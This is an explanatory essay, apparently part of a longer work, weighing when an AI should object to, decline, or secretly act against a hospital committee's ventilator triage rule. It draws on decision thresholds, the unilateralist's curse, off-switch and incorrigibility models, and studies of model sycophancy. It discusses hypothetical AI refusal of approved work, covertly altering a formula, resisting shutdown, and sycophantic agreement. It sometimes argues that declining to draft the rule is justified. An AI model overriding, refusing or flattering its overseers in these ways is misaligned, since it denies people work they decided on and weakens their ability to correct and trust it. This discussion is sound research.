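| Act | B | C | Threshold | Expected gain at 80% |
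|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voicing an objection | 9 | 1 | 10% | 7 |
| Declining to draft the rule | 4 | 6 | 60% | 2 |
| Acting against the instruction | 1 | 19 | 95% | −3 |

An objection from the AI may persuade the committee to change the rule if it is a good one, and otherwise takes up only some of the committee's time. Refusing to write the rule does less good, because the committee can write it itself, and a mistaken refusal might leave the hospital without a rule when the shortage begins. If the AI secretly changed the formula and was wrong, patients could die under a policy nobody had approved, and the hospital could no longer trust the AI with other work.

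With these figures, an AI that is 80% sure should object and decline, but should not change the formula. If nobody else could write the rule in time, the harm from a mistaken refusal might be 16 instead of 6, and the threshold for declining would rise to 80%.

Choosing the figures also takes moral judgment. Someone who thinks the rule gravely wrongs disabled patients will set B high, and someone who thinks it saves lives fairly will set C high, so they may disagree about the threshold for the same reason they disagree about the rule. The committee could reduce this problem by choosing figures for each kind of act before it knows what the AI will object to.

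Pauker and Kassirer also derived two thresholds for doctors who can order a test first. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the higher one, and test in between. Similarly, the AI could ask for an expert panel before it declines. Suppose the panel would back 80% of right corrections and 40% of wrong ones, and the AI would decline only if the panel backed it. An AI that is 60% sure expects to gain nothing by declining at once, but 0.6 × 0.8 × 4 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 6 = 0.96 by asking first. An AI that is 80% sure expects to gain 2 by declining at once and 2.08 by asking first, so the panel is hardly worth a delay.

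### When nobody can check the confidence

The 95% threshold may be impossible to meet on contested questions. Suppose the hospital wants good evidence that the AI is right more than 95% of the time when it claims to be that sure. On medical questions, it could check whether the AI gets 59 answers right in a row, since an AI that was right exactly 95% of the time would do this less than 5% of the time. The hospital can't run this test on moral questions because it has no answers to check against.

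The committee's other evidence is also too weak to raise its credence from 0.4 to 0.95, which would require a combined likelihood ratio of 28.5. Even a unanimous panel of nine raised the committee's credence only to 0.65 once the committee allowed for unreliable experts.

An AI that acts on inflated confidence can do a lot of damage. Suppose it gains 1 when it acts against an instruction and is right, and loses 19 when it is wrong. If it is 97% sure of each correction, it expects to gain 0.97 × 1 − 0.03 × 19 = 0.4 each time it acts. But if only 80% of the corrections are right, it loses 3 on average. The hospital therefore has good reason to forbid it to act against instructions on contested moral questions, however sure it is. This would sometimes stop the AI from preventing a real wrong, but the AI could still object and decline.

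For the lower thresholds, the AI can use proxies to discount its confidence. Suppose expert panels have accepted only 55% of the corrections that the AI gave an 80% chance of being right. If the AI treats its next "80%" as 55%, it should still object to the rule, but it should no longer decline to draft it. This discount will be too large when the AI has seen something the panels have missed. But because the threshold for objecting is low, the AI would still raise most of its good objections.

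### Many conversations and many agents

An ethicist who misjudges the rule misleads one hospital, but an AI can repeat the same mistake in millions of conversations. Repetition alone does not change the threshold, because multiplying B and C by a million leaves C/(B + C) the same. The threshold rises if the harm from mistakes grows faster than the number of conversations. If one hospital wrongly abandons its rule, doctors can compare its results with those of its neighbors, but they can't do this if every hospital has abandoned its rule on the same AI's advice. If losing this comparison raised the harm of a mistaken refusal from 6 to 12 per hospital, the threshold for declining would rise from 60% to 75%. A widely used AI can also shift many people's moral judgments in the same direction, which makes their later agreement weaker evidence.

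Several AIs acting separately create a different problem. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which everyone wants what is best for all and any one member can act alone. If each member acts on their own judgment, the group will act too often, because the member who most overestimates the benefits decides for everyone. In 1859, for example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, thinking they would do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

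Suppose ten AIs could each change a ranking formula that several hospitals share, and that changing it would be a mistake. If each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^10 ≈ 0.40

Ten copies of one model would make many of the same mistakes, so the chance that at least one acts would be closer to 5%. But if one did act, most of the others probably would too.

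A refusal is different if the hospital can ask another AI, because the rule is blocked only if all ten refuse. But if one AI drafts the rule, a second checks it and a third installs it, any one of them can block it. With the same 5% error rate, the chance that at least one wrongly blocks it is about 14%. Bostrom and colleagues treat such vetoes as the same problem in reverse.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Agents can share their reasons, or vote and accept the result. An agent that can't communicate can ask what it should believe if everyone else has decided against acting. In one of their models, a lone agent should act whenever its estimate of an action's value is above zero, but each of four agents should act only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. Agents can also follow a norm that the paper summarizes as "comply in action, defy in thought."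 An AI that followed it could remain 80% sure that the rule is unjust and still leave the decision to the committee.

One objection is that such a norm would have stopped some widely admired dissidents. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them presumably opposed a leak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses the historical record to defend unilateral action. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the record may favor it, but suggest that people remember the successes better than the failures. They also note that a vote's result depends on who takes part, and the public might have voted for Ellsberg's leak. His leak also left the decision about the war to others, whereas an AI that secretly changed the formula would make the decision itself.

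### Disagreement with a peer

The AI should also consider that most of the committee disagrees with it. Philosophers have debated how far people should change their minds when they disagree with an epistemic peer. Kelly (2006) defines peers on a question as people who are equal in general virtues, such as intelligence, honesty and thoroughness, and in their exposure to the relevant evidence and arguments.

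In David Christensen's example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other $45. It seems both should become much less confident, since neither has a reason to think the other made the mistake. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) defends the "equal weight view", that people should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as their own. Elga argues that if people were justified in favoring their own side in every dispute, they could conclude from a series of disagreements alone that they were the better judge, which is absurd.

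Suppose the AI and the committee are peers, and the committee gave the correction a credence of 0.25 before it heard from the AI. A simple way to give both views equal weight is to average them:

(0.80 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.525

The AI should then object but not decline. Even if it had started out certain, its confidence would end up at only 0.625, far below the threshold for acting against the instruction.

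Kelly replies that the reasons themselves also matter. Stewart Cohen's *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* describes Kelly's "total evidence view", on which one peer should sometimes give extra weight to their own opinion because the evidence supports it. If the arguments about triage support a credence of 0.8, the AI has judged them well and the committee badly, so it would be odd if both had to end up at the same credence in between. On Kelly's view, the AI might stay above 60% and decline to draft the rule.

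However, an AI that had misjudged the arguments could feel just as sure as one that had judged them well. Kelly's defenders can answer that this is true of all reasoning, and that people who reason well should not have to give up their conclusions just because others reason badly. This may be right about what the AI ought to believe, but the committee still needs a policy that covers both AIs that reason well and AIs that don't. Averaging would better protect the committee from AIs that reason badly.

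It is also doubtful that the AI and the committee are peers. The AI has probably read far more philosophy, while the members know more about their hospital and patients, and some may know what it is like to live with a disability. Training may also have given the AI habits unrelated to justice. Elga notes that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions too, so they may not regard each other as peers. The AI and a supporter of the rule may likewise disagree about lotteries, disability and the value of a longer life. If they set those disagreements aside, they have little left by which to judge each other's reliability. This might allow both the AI and the committee to keep their views.

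If the AI were clearly superior, the committee might have reason to defer to it. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) discusses "AI preemptionism", the view that the verdict of a reliably accurate AI should replace a person's own reasons. This view might suit a well-tested diagnostic system, but nobody has shown that any AI is reliably accurate on the ventilator question.

*The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025) points out that the AI can learn more from the content of the disagreement than from the fact that it exists. The AI has little reason to lower its confidence if the members reject the correction because they have misread the life tables, but it has good reason to if they have thought of a group of patients that it overlooked.

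### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a well-known model in AI safety, gives an AI another reason to leave decisions to people. It describes a robot that wants to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to either let it proceed or switch it off.

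*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of a robot, Rob, that could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90, so it is 90% sure that she would want the hotel. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 90% chance that Alice says yes, in which case the booking is worth 45 on average. If she says no, the value is 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 on average.

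Asking is slightly better because Alice rejects only the bookings that would be bad for her. With a range from −40 to 60, Rob is less sure, and the advantage of asking is larger (asking yields 18 on average, compared with 10 for acting at once). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring is never worse than acting at once if the person approves exactly the actions that are good for them.

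People don't always choose well. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. A committee of informed adults is very different from a toddler, but an AI that corrects the committee implies that the committee has made a moral mistake.

Neth shows that even a small chance of error can remove the reason to defer. If Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, which is less than 40 once ε is above about 1.2%. Committees are surely wrong more often than that on contested moral questions. An AI that deferred only because of this calculation might stop deferring when it was confident that its principal was wrong. Neth grants that ignoring a mistaken order can be rational for an AI with reasonable starting beliefs, but the model was appealing because designers would not have to get those beliefs exactly right.

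*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers an AI with an error in its model of human values. In the paper's example, there is a 10% chance that the AI has a sign error and treats a large loss as a gain. In half of those cases, it does something that causes a loss of 50, even if people tell it to shut down. This happens 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5. Because the most anyone can gain is 2, people would do better not to use the AI. A version that always obeys the shutdown command can gain 0.9 on average, if it cannot find a way around the command.

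Uncertainty gives an AI a reason to consult people only while it expects to learn something from them. If it expects to learn nothing from the committee's answer, it no longer has that reason to wait. This matters for philosophical corrections because the AI may have already heard every argument the committee is likely to make.

The AI may also know things that people don't. In one example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), an AI has a program that may delete some files. Only the AI knows which operating system the program suits, and only the person knows which one the computer runs. If the AI always asks before running the program, the average payoff is 1. If it runs the less dangerous kind of program at once and asks only about the other, the average payoff is 1.75. But if the AI can tell the person everything it has observed, the person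 can make every decision without lowering the payoff. This is a reason for an AI to explain its objection fully and then leave the decision to the committee. However, the paper also shows that limited communication can sometimes make an AI defer less.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) finds that a robot can always do better by inferring what an imperfect person wants than by following literal orders. It still suggests that robots should err on the side of obedience, partly because a robot's model of the person may be wrong. In the ventilator case, these results give the hospital reason not to rely on the AI's uncertainty alone to stop it from disobeying instructions. A firm rule against such acts would apply however sure the AI was.

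### Speaking up early and speaking up too often

The best time for the AI to object is before it drafts the rule, when the committee can still gather evidence and change the rule easily. Once staff have trained with the rule and the shortage has begun, an objection might gain only 3 if it is right and lose 2 if it is wrong, so the AI's threshold for objecting would rise from 10% to 40%. An early objection also gives the committee time to look for another drafter if the AI plans to decline. If the AI says nothing, the members might take its silence for agreement, even though it is 80% sure they are wrong.

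A 10% threshold would make an AI object very often. Suppose it reviews 100 instructions and thinks each has a 15% chance of being seriously wrong. If it is well calibrated and objects to all of them, it will be right 15 times and wrong 85 times. If the benefit of a correct objection (B) is 9 and the harm of a wrong one (C) is 1, the objections are worth 15 × 9 − 85 × 1 = 50. But the committee may soon stop reading them carefully. If it takes only a third of them seriously, B falls to 3 and the total becomes 15 × 3 − 85 × 1 = −40. The threshold is then 25%, so the AI should have kept most of these doubts to itself or listed them briefly in one place.

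Moral objections may also make people more defensive than other kinds do. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) argues that the function of moral language is to sanction people. If so, a committee that might simply correct an error in its life tables may feel accused when told that its rule "wrongs" patients.

Constant moral advice can weaken people's own judgment too. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* suggests that people follow advice partly because it lets them escape a dilemma with little effort, and chatbots make advice easy to get. In their study of conversations with Claude, Sharma and colleagues counted it as value distortion when users adopt confident moral evaluations without critical engagement. By this standard, even a correct objection from an AI could harm the committee if the members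 accepted it without thinking.

These arguments bear on how the AI should object as well as how often. *SpecEval* (2025), a test of whether models follow their developers' guidelines, includes a user who asks whether to report a coworker for stealing. The bad answer calls silence cowardly and complicit. The good one gives considerations on both sides, notes that the user may not know the coworker's full situation, and mentions anonymous hotlines. The ventilator AI could similarly say once which premise it doubts and why, and include the best reply to its own argument.

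The AI could also offer an alternative if it declines. In a scenario from *When Robots Say No* (2025), a supervisor tells a robot to carry a crate too heavy for it. The robot can refuse by citing a safety concern, or offer to fetch a dolly. The AI might similarly offer to draft rules based on a lottery or short-term survival. If this reduced the harm of a mistaken refusal from 6 to 2, the threshold for declining would fall from 60% to 33%.

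### What deployed models do

Models often agree with people when they shouldn't. Researchers call this sycophancy, and they can study it without knowing the right answers. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines it as affirming a user's beliefs, preferences or self-image in a way that reduces independent reasoning or appropriate correction, even if the model says nothing false. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists two forms of it for moral questions: approving a moral stance to please the user without engaging with its difficulty, and building on a one-sided account of someone who isn't in the conversation.

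*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when users mentioned manipulation or deception. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more, so developers who train models on users' ratings may make sycophancy worse.

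Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives more recent figures. Researchers randomly sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 from different users, and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. They used an automatic classifier to detect signs such as unwillingness to push back or more praise than was deserved.

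| Conversations | Share with sycophantic behavior |
|---|---|
| All personal guidance | 9% |
| Relationships | 25% |
| Spirituality | 38% |
| User did not push back | 9% |
| User pushed back | 18% |

The last two rows matter most for corrections, because a committee that disagrees with its AI will push back. Pushback may not cause the sycophancy, since people may push back more in conversations where Claude is already less likely to stay neutral. The classifier was also a Claude model, and Anthropic checked only a small subset of its judgments by hand.

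Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship conversations in which users pushed back. When tested on real relationship-advice conversations where earlier models had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Other things changed between the two models, so the new training may not explain the whole improvement.

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) tested how 14 models respond to pushback. The researchers asked the models for facts, explanations and advice in fields including health, law, politics and religion, then challenged the answers with short replies such as "That's baseless" or "You're not qualified to advise on this." Across 32,340 responses, the models kept their claim in 65%, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it in 1.5%. They also validated the user in 85% of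 responses, so a model that tells the committee it has a good point may not have changed its view.

GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of responses, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%. These figures don't show which model is better, because the models may have been right to drop some claims. When giving health advice, models deferred to someone else, often a doctor, in 57% of responses, which would not help a committee that already includes doctors.

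The rate at which models oppose people's values is harder to interpret. *Values in the Wild* (2025) sorts Claude's responses on a scale from strong support for a user's values to strong resistance, with a separate category for reframing them. In one of its examples of resistance, Claude repeatedly refuses to help a user invade someone's privacy. Few informed people would dispute that refusal, so we could infer little from a count of such cases about how Claude treats a thoughtful committee on a contested question.

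Models can also be too timid and too preachy in the same answer. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compared four models' answers to 11,565 requests for advice from an online community with the community's highest-rated reply to each. Most of the models were small and cheap. They named warning signs about as often as the community did, but did not recommend the solutions it endorsed. When a woman wrote that her partner tracked her location and restricted her friendships, the top reply began by calling this "textbook abuse."

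The models also talked about boundaries, healing and self-worth whatever the topic, while the community saved such language for particular topics. The coefficient of variation for this language, which is the standard deviation across topics divided by the mean, was 0.99 for the community and 0.39 for the models. A committee that received the same moral vocabulary with every draft would find it hard to tell which objections were serious.

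The community's replies are not ground truth, however, because its members had also heard only one side of each story. Anthropic considers a confident verdict on a partner's behavior sycophantic when it is based on a one-sided account. The models may have been right to hold back in some of these cases and wrong in others.

The committee can test its own AI by challenging the correction in two separate conversations. In one, the committee could say only that the correction is baseless. In the other, it could give its best argument, such as the years of life that other patients would lose. An AI that responds to reasons should keep its view in the first conversation and at least reconsider it in the second. If the AI gives way equally often in both, or never gives way, the committee can learn almost nothing about the rule from how it responds.
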